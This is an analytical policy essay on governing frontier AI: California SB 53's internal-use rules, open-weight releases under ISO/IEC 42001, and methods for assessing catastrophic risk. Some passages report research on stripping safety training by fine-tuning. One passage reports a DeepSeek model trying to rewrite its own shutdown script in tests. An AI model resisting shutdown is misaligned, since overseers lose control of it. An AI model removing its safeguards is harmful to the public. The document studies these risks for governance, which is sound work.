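The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the public reports it requires on new models do not cover a model used only inside the company. But the Act has other provisions for internal use, which apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Each of these companies must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally" (item 4 of the required contents). It must also describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight (item 10). The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary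 of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover internal use, which ISO/IEC 42001 lets a developer leave out. The framework must also address catastrophic risk by name. The Act is about as permissive as the standard on how much risk is acceptable. Delaney and colleagues note that it requires a company to describe its safeguards and follow its plan but sets no minimum for what the plan contains.

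Kwon and Casper find further weaknesses, which New York's nearly identical provisions share. Neither state defines "extensively", so a company could measure it by the number of users, the hours of use or how much its work depends on the model. Both states also receive summaries without the underlying data and cannot independently check them.

The missing data could matter a good deal. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. An official who had only a summary could hardly have spotted these problems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal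 models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the spring, so closer examination is feasible.

Quarterly summaries can also arrive late. If a model spends 42 days in internal use, as Mythos Preview did before its announcement, and the start date is random, there is a 54% chance that the whole period falls between two reports 91 days apart. With a yearly audit, the chance is 88%. The state or the auditor may still read about it afterwards. Delaney and colleagues instead want a company to report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would argue why this use is safe, covering both the model's own misbehaviour and misuse by employees. A developer could adopt that trigger under clause 8.4, where it would fit well with the impact assessment.

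### One internal launch under two systems

Suppose the imaginary developer finishes its training run, and novices using the model score 48 on the virus test, above the threshold of 40. The research division wants its 400 staff to use the model as a coding agent. The platform division's filter screens only customers' requests, so the internal version has no filter.

Under the minimal system, a research manager can give everyone access to the model within hours by sending an email, without anyone assessing whether an employee might misuse it. This doesn't breach ISO/IEC 42001, because research is out of scope. The developer is large enough for SB 53 to apply, so it should have a published framework covering extensive internal use. If the manager ignores that framework, the company may be breaking the law even though its certificate remains valid.

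A few weeks later, engineers in the platform division start using the model to rewrite the content filter. Because this use of AI falls inside the certified boundary, the division would have trouble justifying leaving out the controls on use. An auditor could ask for an assessment of what happens if the model writes a faulty filter. That assessment would be useful, but it would cover perhaps a dozen engineers and would not cover the 400 researchers.

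The extended system delays the launch because one of its objectives is to use no model above the threshold until outside testers have tried and failed to break the model's safeguards. The company therefore has to add a filter to the internal version and have it tested. The Safety Board then gives 50 researchers access, on condition that a person reviews every change the model makes to training code. The model makes 300 changes a day, and ten reviewers can read 40 each, so they could handle another 100.

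The arrangement works, so the research division expands access to 100 people, then 200, then all 400. After eight weeks the model is making 2,400 changes a day, and the reviewers can read only one in six. If they quietly skip the rest, an auditor can prove the nonconformity from the logs, which is an advantage over the minimal system. The company could instead deal with the problem openly by hiring 50 more reviewers, restricting the model to 400 changes a day, or asking the Safety Board to limit review to "significant" changes. ISO/IEC 42001 permits all three if the company assesses the risk and follows its own procedure, and narrowing the review requirement is by far the cheapest.

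The company can also dispute whether the growth called for a new assessment. Each step only doubled the number of users, and the model had not changed, so even the trigger that Delaney and colleagues propose might not apply. A stricter extended system would require a new assessment whenever the number of users doubles or the model gains a new permission. Here that would mean three assessments in eight weeks, and the research division would object.

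The company's next summary to California could accurately state that staff review significant changes to training code, even though five in six changes are now made without staff reading them. An official reading the summary would learn this only if the company also reported the share of changes that a human expert reviews, as Charnock and colleagues recommend.

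## Can it govern the release of model weights?

A company that has given too many of its staff access to a model can revoke that access, but once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses the ability to revoke access, detect misuse and improve safeguards, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

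*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organization Concordia AI, goes through risk management stage by stage and marks the steps that depend on the developer keeping control of the model.

### What happens to the safeguards

Many safeguards on a hosted model are separate programs on the developer's servers, like the imaginary developer's content filter. Anyone who runs the weights privately can leave these programs out. The model keeps any training to refuse dangerous requests, but others can train it further. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. The attacker doesn't need to write the examples, since the model can generate them. Methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge are also fragile, and researchers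 have broken some by training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model on ordinary data for a harmless purpose.

Only one group needs the skill to strip out a model's safeguards deliberately, because it can then publish the stripped version for people with no expertise to download. Size is some obstacle, since Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters, needs at least 217 GB. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) calls this a brutal hurdle. Even so, the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, along with three further-trained versions and 37 compressed ones.

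Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is the most durable protection, because later users cannot reactivate knowledge the model never acquired. But they can still give the model the missing documents or connect it to a search engine.

### What remains of the management cycle

ISO/IEC 42001 assumes that an organization can monitor its AI system in operation and correct it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, some of the standard's steps still work, but others fail because the developer cannot monitor or correct the copies that other people run.

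| Step | What the developer can do after publication |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation (A.6.2.7) | Supply test results and warnings with the files, as before |
| Reports of harm (A.8) | Receive them, though often without learning who ran the model or how they had altered it |
| Customers' responsibilities (A.10) | Set licence terms, which altered copies do not reliably carry with them |
| Monitoring and logs (A.6.2.6, A.6.2.8) | Watch only the copies it hosts itself |
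| Repairs (A.6.2.6) | Publish a better version, which nobody has to install |
| Repeated risk assessment (8.2) | Learn that the release was a mistake |
| Corrective action (clause 10) | Correct its own procedures, but not other people's copies |
| Retirement | Take down its own download page |
| Management review and improvement (9.3, 10.1) | Apply the lessons to the next model |

Makers of ordinary products have a milder version of this problem. A brake manufacturer cannot force drivers to answer a recall, but brakes, unlike model weights, wear out and are hard to copy.

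An auditor might not notice how much monitoring and control a developer loses by releasing weights, because developers often sell hosted access to the same model. There will still be logs, complaints and updates to inspect, but they will all come from the hosted copy, which is the easiest to control. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect ways to monitor the released copies, such as looking for patterns of misuse on the hosted service and tracking altered versions on public sites. A developer could learn of a problem this way, but could seldom do anything about it.

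### Does the standard treat this decision differently?

Nearly all the protection a management system can give outsiders from a published model therefore has to come before the upload. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no stricter test for irreversible decisions. Its deployment control applies in the same way to a chatbot that the developer can quickly switch off and to weights that it cannot recall.

An auditor would still have two useful arguments. First, the impact assessment must cover foreseeable misuse, and the removal of safeguards is foreseeable because "uncensored" versions of many open models already circulate. An assessment that covered only the version that refuses dangerous requests would be hard to defend. Second, moving from hosted access to publication looks like a significant change, which would call for new risk and impact assessments even if the model stayed the same. Tse and colleagues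 likewise recommend new tests whenever the mode of release changes.

Both arguments support only a better assessment. The standard does not require a second approval for the weights, a waiting period or a stricter limit on dangerous capability. Tse and colleagues argue for stricter limits, because a published model is open to more kinds of attacker, with fewer controls to stop them. They want developers to assess the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from the weights, and to compare it with society's ability to withstand the harm. For instance, a model that helps with work on viruses is less dangerous where companies that make DNA must screen their orders. But published weights reach every country at once, so the limit would presumably have to suit the least prepared countries.

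A yearly audit is even less likely to catch a decision to release weights in time than it is to catch a training run. If a developer publishes the weights two weeks after announcing a model, an audit visit on a random date has only about a 4% chance of falling between the announcement and the release.

### OpenAI's tests before gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company considered before the release. The first was whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" capability threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

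To answer the first question, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI simulated an attack in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and solve specialist problems, including finding errors that another model had inserted in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking contests.

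The altered model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model below the "High" threshold, by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the others. On four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than an open model from DeepSeek. It fell short of human experts at debugging protocols and scored below o3 in cybersecurity. On the second question, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model had not reached "High" in either field, and the company went ahead with the release.

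Giving gpt-oss malicious training and measuring what it can then do is much closer to the right test than asking whether it refuses bad requests, which is how other developers had usually estimated the danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison was biased because they did not give the rival open models the same training. They therefore underestimated what those models could do and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

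Published weights remain available after the methods used to test them become outdated. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, so every gain came from later training. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 in about two months. Few attackers have Z.ai's expertise, but the jump suggests that a developer's worst-case estimate can go out of date quickly.

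The gpt-oss work is also a reason for caution about filtering training data. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology-related training data and found no substantial effect on the model's biological ability. Tse and colleagues report better results from studies that filtered out hazardous content. These findings need not conflict, since a model may learn a fact well from half the documents that contain it.

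### Meta's thresholds

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 dealt with release more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Under the framework, Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic outcome, and it would stop developing one that would "uniquely" enable such an outcome. Because of the word "uniquely", the threshold for stopping development depended on what people could already do by other means. Tse and colleagues cite Meta's later Advanced AI Scaling Framework as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped.

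### Chinese developers in 2026

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and until recently they disclosed little about how they decided to release them. In September 2025 DIGITIMES relayed a newspaper report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, but gave no details of its scope or timing.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which gave governments a short time to examine the model first. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government evaluators tested its hacking abilities in that period. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not run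 code of its choice in any of the 41 tasks on a component of the Chrome browser, whereas the best comparison models did so in 20 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot published the weights after these tests.

Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights until 28 August to test and strengthen its controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Vetted security partners tried the model first, and wider access followed before the weights were released. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding software flaws than the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It was well behind at exploiting them, scoring 54.4 on ExploitBench against 78.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 76.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

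*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia later wrote its framework with Z.ai, so it is not disinterested, but the delay did happen. It is less clear what the delay achieved. Z.ai said it protected the model by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the weights. The licence adds a security review, but IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that this applies only to organizations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, so few criminals will be subject to it.

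DeepSeek published a general policy on 3 December. It requires separate approvals for hosted access and for publishing the weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Before publishing weights, the company will test the model without its server-side safeguards in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Testing this way makes sense because, about a week before the policy came out, Concordia had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards, compared with 12% with them.

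The policy then sorts models into three tiers in each area:

- **L1:** weaker than the strongest open model. DeepSeek can publish the weights under its standard procedure.
- **L2:** at least as capable as the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones. Publication requires measures to reduce the risk, an analysis of whether the model approaches a "red line", and approval by an ethics committee.
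- **L3:** level with the leading closed models or better. DeepSeek will not publish the weights unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red line.

According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous capability if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The committee has at least seven members. According to 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), they come from the management, safety and legal teams but also from product and operations, and outside experts take part only when invited. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses of L3 models. The policy is two days old, so there is no record yet of how strictly the company applies it.

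All of this would fit into an ISO/IEC 42001 management system, but the standard does not include separate approvals like DeepSeek's. It is unclear whether the Chinese government will demand more. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

### The case for publishing

Open weights have substantial benefits, including several for safety. Researchers who study a model's internals often need its parameters, and AISI uses open models for some of its safety research. Anyone can test a published model without the developer's permission, whereas the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have to accept redactions. Outsiders still cannot see how the developer decided to release the weights, but they can check many of its claims about the model.

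Open weights also give users local control. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to a supplier, and the supplier cannot change or discontinue the model. Speakers of less common languages can adapt a model to their language even if the developer had little commercial reason to do so. Cybersecurity defenders can also adapt models for their own tools.

Competition is the third benefit. AISI spent about $85 on one long hacking exercise with either of two Claude models, and estimates that the same exercise costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did less well, and low prices also help attackers, but customers clearly gain from the choice. If nobody published weights, a few companies would decide who could use the most capable models and on what terms.

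A developer could therefore do harm by withholding a model as well as by publishing it. ISO/IEC 42001 allows a developer to weigh these harms against each other, since its definition of risk covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. However, a developer cannot undo a release, while it can still publish weights it has withheld.

### Compared with what?

Supporters of openness argue that a developer should judge a release by what it adds to the models people can already obtain. If an attacker can download an equally capable model today, withholding another one protects few people and loses the benefits of releasing it. OpenAI gave this comparison extra weight for gpt-oss because it would have few ways to intervene after the release, and DeepSeek built the comparison into its tiers.

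The argument is sound for a single release, provided the developer compares what attackers can actually do with each model. The developer of a closed model can block attackers, so they can't use it as freely as an open one. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. They call this an upper bound, so matching it does not prove that a release gives attackers nothing new.

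The argument weakens over a series of releases. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even when each looks acceptable. The baseline is also moving fast. AISI found that the leading open models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare. A developer that publishes a model because a rival is about to do so leaves all defenders less time.

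DeepSeek's policy partly avoids this problem because a model that would raise the open baseline must also pass the red-line analysis. ISO/IEC 42001 allows a company to use the baseline comparison alone. An auditor could ask how the company chose its baseline but could not insist on an absolute limit.

### What the European Code adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* treats publishing the weights as part of the risk decision. Its examples of safety measures include staged access, in which a developer might start with vetted users, widen access as it learns from them, and withhold the weights at first. Safeguards must also be robust enough for the planned method of distribution, including against attempts to remove them by further training. Refusal training alone would rarely meet that requirement for an open-weight release.

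The limits on the Code's duty to protect weights from theft make sense, since there is little point in protecting what anyone can already get. Before a developer ends that duty by publishing a model's weights, it must find the risk acceptable without relying on controls that the release will remove. The exemption for models weaker than one already public covers only security, so the developer must still assess the release.

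The developer still writes the criteria, but the Code is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 here because it makes the decision to proceed depend on whether the safeguards suit the form of release.

### One release under two systems

The hypothetical developer's research division wants to release its model's weights. Novices who use the model without safeguards score 48 on the virus test, above the company's threshold of 40. The version planned for release is trained to refuse requests for this kind of help, and novices who use it score 21, barely above the 20 they score without a model. With the strongest model already available for download, novices score 43 once its refusals are removed.

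Under the minimal system, which does not cover research, a research manager sees the 21 and uploads the files. Within a week, somebody publishes a version that no longer refuses. The platform division's filter still blocks virus questions from its own customers, but they can now get the answers elsewhere. At its next risk assessment, the division could rate its own service as less risky than before, reasoning that it adds little to what is freely available.

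Under the extended system, the release has to wait for the outside testers. They will almost certainly succeed if they are allowed to train the model, but if they can only type questions, they might well fail, and the release would go ahead. A test on the scale of OpenAI's might cost $2 million, little more than 1% of the $144 million training run, so cost is a weak reason to choose the weaker test. ISO/IEC 42001 allows either test, as long as the company can defend its method as valid.

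Suppose the Safety Board insists on the stronger test, and novices score 50 with the testers' altered model. The research division could train a new model without the dangerous data, or give vetted researchers access on the company's own servers. It could also argue that 50 is only seven points above the best open model, and persuade management to replace the threshold with a limit of seven points above that model. If the company and then three rivals each released a model at this limit, the best open model would rise from 43 to 50, 57, 64 and then 71, while every company met its own criteria.

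Suppose instead that the Safety Board requires the stronger test, but the staff in charge let the testers use only typed questions, and the company releases the weights. Seven months later, an auditor discovers this and records a nonconformity. The company retrains the staff, corrects the procedure and retests the model with the stronger test, but people who downloaded the weights are still running their copies.

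## Can organizational risk assessment handle catastrophic risk?

Every release and training run in the examples so far depended on someone deciding that a risk was acceptable. To decide that, a company has to settle what counts as a risk, whose losses to include and how to weigh a small chance of enormous harm. International standards define risk in two ways, and a company may rank the same two dangers differently depending on which it uses.

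### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This wording is common even in safety work. For example, it appears in *Risk*, a glossary entry in the EU railway agency's (ERA's) material on safety management. ISO/IEC 42001 shortens the definition to "effect of uncertainty", but under clause 6.1.2 an organization still looks for risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives.

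ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This definition applies whether or not the injured people are customers, and whether or not the manufacturer has any objective concerning them.

The guide also has a different test for when a risk is low enough. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organization writes its own criteria. Guide 51 recommends reducing a risk until it is tolerable, meaning at a level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". The manufacturer often still makes the assessment and can take cost-effectiveness into account, but it has to argue from what society accepts rather than from its own appetite for risk.

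ISO (2022), in the introduction to its risk vocabulary, recommends its definitions for "risks faced by organizations". They suit a company that wants to know whether it will survive the year, but they cause problems when the company applies them to risks it imposes on other people. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's research service, finds that existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organizations using AI, which is fundamentally different from protecting individuals. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise says that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not align with the quality management system the AI Act requires.

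That criticism is slightly too harsh, because ISO/IEC 42001 does require organizations to assess consequences for individuals and societies. Guide 51 also has a gap, since its definition of harm doesn't obviously include a manipulated election or a discriminatory decision. JRC regards fundamental rights as a new element even for standards modelled on product safety. But Guide 51's definition fits well for a virus or an attack on a power grid.

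### An outage and a disaster

Suppose the imaginary developer faces two risks in the coming year. There is a 50% chance of an outage that costs it $2 million in refunds and lost sales. There is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody uses its model to cause a disaster with $10 billion in losses, most of which would fall on people who have never dealt with the company. The expected loss, meaning the probability multiplied by the loss, is the same for both:

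- Outage: 0.5 × $2 million = $1 million a year
- Disaster: 0.0001 × $10 billion = $1 million a year

But the company is worth $1 billion, so it cannot lose more than that. If the disaster happens, the company goes bankrupt and other people bear the remaining $9 billion. The company's own expected loss is therefore 0.0001 × $1 billion, or $100,000 a year. Counting only its own losses, it would rate the outage as ten times as serious as the disaster.

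This affects which safeguards the company will pay for. Society would benefit from a safeguard that costs $300,000 a year and reliably prevents the disaster, because it avoids $1 million in expected losses. The company avoids only $100,000, so it loses $200,000 a year by installing the safeguard. Liability law alone would not fix this, because a court cannot collect money the company doesn't have. A company large enough to pay the full $10 billion would have the same problem with a larger disaster.

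Under Guide 51, the order reverses. The disaster counts in full, while the outage hardly counts as a safety risk because refunds and lost sales injure nobody and damage no property. The outage would count if, for example, a hospital was relying on the model at the time.

### How a risk matrix treats them

Many organizations sort risks with a matrix instead of calculating expected losses. They choose a row for severity and a column for probability, and read off a rating. The *Risk Assessment Matrix* from a US Army course is a typical one:

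| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Moderate |
| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Moderate | Low |
| Marginal | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Moderate | Low | Low | Low | Low |

If the developer classifies the outage as "marginal" and "likely" and the disaster as "catastrophic" and "unlikely", the matrix rates both as moderate. This is the same result as comparing the expected loss to everyone. It is better than the result from the company's own expected loss, because an event that bankrupts the company belongs in the top row no matter who else it hurts.

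The result is fragile, however. One objective in the minimal system is to keep the service running 99.9% of the time, and a manager might reasonably call an outage that breaks it "critical". The outage then becomes a high risk and ranks ahead of the disaster. The Army's matrix supports this reasoning because it describes an extremely high risk in terms of mission failure, which is judged against the Army's own objectives.

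The top row also has no upper limit. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion instead of $10 billion, the expected loss rises a thousandfold, to $1 billion a year, but the rating is still moderate. Moving a catastrophe from the "seldom" probability column to "unlikely" lowers its rating from high to moderate, and with no record of past disasters, an auditor could hardly prove which column was right.

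Whether a company accepts a risk depends on its risk criteria. Under the minimal system's original criteria, the company accepted any risk expected to cost it less than $5 million. It would therefore accept both the outage and the disaster, and it would accept the disaster at any probability below 1 in 200. A different company might refuse any risk with more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of doing $1 billion of damage to the public. That company would accept the outage and reject the disaster. An auditor could fault the $5 million rule, but could not require the first company to adopt the stricter limit.

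### Standards and frontier frameworks, stage by stage

Frontier developers use capability thresholds for their most serious risks and seldom calculate expected losses. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an October 2025 memo by Ziosi and colleagues, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with risk standards at each stage of an assessment. Companies have since revised some of these frameworks, but the comparison still shows what the frameworks and the standards each lack.

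| Stage | Risk standards | Frontier safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Ask how to measure likelihood and consequences, and how to treat several risks together | Set capability thresholds, mostly in words, with little explanation of the level chosen |
| Identifying risks | Describe a broad search, including the limits of what assessors know | Start mainly from a fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks |
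| Analysing risks | Recommend several complementary techniques and a check on existing controls | Rely heavily on model tests, with early results that trigger deeper ones |
| Comparing with criteria | Call for a recorded decision, approved at the right level | Link thresholds to decisions such as stopping development, but rarely explain the comparison |
| Treating risks | Require a justified plan and a judgement on the remaining risk | Name specific safeguards, but seldom explain how the company will put them in place |

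The triggers improve on the standards. Microsoft, for instance, looks for early signs of a dangerous capability and tests the model more thoroughly if it finds them. Guide 51 gives detailed advice on analysing risk but has no such step. Standards such as ISO/IEC 23894 also do not usually mention safeguards like misuse filters, or a staged release that gives outsiders time to prepare. A company that relied on the standards alone would have a sound procedure but little guidance on when to retest a model or how to respond to the results.

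The frameworks have the opposite weakness. The imaginary developer's threshold of 40 on the virus test triggers a decision, but the number doesn't measure how likely an outbreak is or how many people it might kill. Thresholds for different dangers also may not be comparable. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether a given tier represented the same combination of severity and probability for biological weapons as for automated AI research.

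Aviation has a limit that does express risk. Failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours, which is about once in 114,155 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. With 10,000 aircraft constantly in the air, the limit would allow about one such failure every 11 years. Because the limit is a rate, anyone can calculate what it means for a larger fleet, which they can't do with a score of 40.

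### From a tolerable risk to a threshold

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose working in the other direction, from a stated amount of risk to the thresholds that would keep a model within it:

1. **Set a risk tolerance.** This is preferably a probability and a severity per unit of time, such as less than a given chance of a given amount of damage each year. Where severity is hard to measure, the developer can describe a scenario and limit its probability.
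2. **Model the risk.** The developer breaks the path from the model to the harm into steps and estimates each one, with help from experts.
3. **Set thresholds in pairs.** A "key risk indicator" measures the danger, for instance by a test score. A "key control indicator" measures how well the safeguards work. If the first reaches its threshold, the second must reach its own.
4. **Stop if the safeguards fall short.** Development goes on hold until they are good enough.

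In their fictional hacking example, if a model solves 60% of the tasks in the Cybench test, the company must protect the model at a specified security level to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

The tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold are linked, so fixing two of them determines the third. In a very simplified version of the virus danger, suppose 100 people a year try to misuse the imaginary developer's model, the filter stops 98 of them, and each of the two who get help has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing the disaster. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 10,000. If the company will tolerate only 1 in 100,000, the filter has to stop 99.8% of these people. If the next model doubles each person's chance of success, the filter has to stop 99.9%.

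A developer could write all of this into an ISO/IEC 42001 management system or a frontier safety framework. But Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle set the risk tolerance through a democratically legitimate process, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the limit for aircraft. Until then, they want developers to state their tolerance openly and consult the public about it. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require a company to publish its criteria or ask outsiders whether those criteria are reasonable.

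### Problems that a procedure cannot solve

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi et al., April 2026) examines what is still missing from this kind of assessment. One problem is that capability is only a stand-in for risk. In the virus example, if 1,000 people a year tried to misuse the model instead of 100, the risk would rise tenfold but the test score would stay the same, so a company that watched only the score would miss the increase.

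Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers usually judge each risk separately and leave the total unclear. Ten independent risks of 1 in 10,000 add up to about 1 in 1,000, so a company could pass its own test by dividing one broad danger into ten narrow ones. Adding risks together has drawbacks too, because a disease outbreak, a wave of fraud and a loss of privacy are hard to put on one scale. Some industries let a reduction in one risk make up for an increase in another. A weighted total could allow a greater danger from viruses because the model had become less useful to fraudsters, which would be a strange result. They leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

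Many developers also leave out the safety margins that the European Code requires. If the virus test could understate a model's ability by ten points, a company with a threshold of 40 should act once a model scores 30.

Ziosi and colleagues sort these problems by type. They class the inconsistent use of acceptance criteria as a failure of implementation, which better management could do much to fix. They see the difficulty of tying criteria to harm, and of adding risks up, as a mismatch between frontier AI and traditional risk management. Modelling dangers that have little historical data is a third type of problem, because scientists have not agreed how to do it. This problem stems less from ISO/IEC 42001 than from the state of knowledge, so a standard written for frontier developers would face it too.

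### Can existing tools correct the assessment?

A defender of the standards can reply that both losses to outsiders and rare events are old problems with established remedies. The impact assessment deals with much of the problem of losses to outsiders. A note in ISO/IEC 42001, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, suggests using the impact assessment to assess consequences within the risk assessment. A developer that did this properly would record the disaster as a $10 billion loss to society, even though its own loss could not exceed $1 billion.

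This is a good answer to the complaint about definitions, because once the company has recorded the $10 billion figure, it matters less whether it started from the definition of risk in ISO 31000 or the one in Guide 51. But the company still chooses the criteria that determine how much weight the figure gets. It also has to supply a probability, and the impact assessment clause covers only consequences.

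Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), an unchanged adoption of the international standard IEC 31010, catalogues dozens of techniques for rare events. Event trees follow the possible results of an initial failure, and fault trees work backwards from an accident to its causes. The Delphi technique collects estimates from experts over several rounds. The catalogue also includes two measures from finance, which give very different results for the two example risks. Value at risk is the loss that a company will not exceed in, say, 99% of years. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of years.

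| Yearly measure | Outage | Disaster, counting everyone's losses | Disaster, counting only the company's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Value at risk, 99% | $2 million | $0 | $0 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | $2 million | $100 million | $10 million |

Value at risk excludes the disaster, because it happens in fewer than 1% of years. Expected shortfall ranks the disaster well above the outage, even when the company counts only its own losses. Both techniques are respectable, and ISO/IEC 42001 permits either.

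Another technique in the catalogue, the frequency-number diagram, corrects a weakness in the hacking illustration. A limit of 1% a year on $500 million in damage would permit the example's $10 billion disaster, which does twenty times as much damage but has only a 0.01% chance. A frequency-number diagram sets a limit for every size of accident, usually measured in deaths, and the permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. The size can also be measured in money. If the permitted frequency fell with the square of the damage, the limit for a $10 billion disaster would be 1 in 40,000 a year, and the example disaster would exceed it.

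Some established techniques would make the problem worse. Ziosi and colleagues mention risk-bearing capacity, which measures how much risk an organization can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. Using it for a developer worth $1 billion would repeat the original error. Cost-benefit analysis works poorly when harm to the public is hard to price. Robust decision making may suit frontier AI better, since it tests each option against many possible futures instead of relying on one forecast. Planners already use it for climate and disaster risks, but its value for decisions about frontier models is largely untested.

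### What evidence is there on probability?

The 1 in 10,000 figure in the example is invented, and a real developer would find it very hard to measure the actual probability. Within a few years, it would learn roughly how often its service fails. But it would need about 30,000 years without a disaster to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the yearly probability of one is below 1 in 10,000. Ten similar developers pooling their records would still need about 3,000 years each.

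Databases of AI incidents help identify dangers, but Ziosi and colleagues warn against treating them as representative. Many depend on voluntary reports, which favour incidents that attract public attention, and none can contain a kind of accident that hasn't happened yet.

The alternative is to estimate the steps that lead to a disaster. Some of the evidence is fairly good. The developer can attack its own filter thousands of times and count how often the filter fails. It can compare novices who have the model's help with those who don't, and it can look for suspicious requests in its logs. It knows much less about how many people want to cause an outbreak, and it cannot ethically test whether success with harmless stand-ins would carry over to a real virus.

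Small errors in the estimates multiply. If each of the three numbers in the simple virus model could be five times too high or too low, the yearly risk could be anywhere from 1 in 80 to 1 in 1.25 million, and the expected loss to everyone anywhere from $125 million to $8,000. Reporting only a single figure of $1 million would hide nearly all of that uncertainty.

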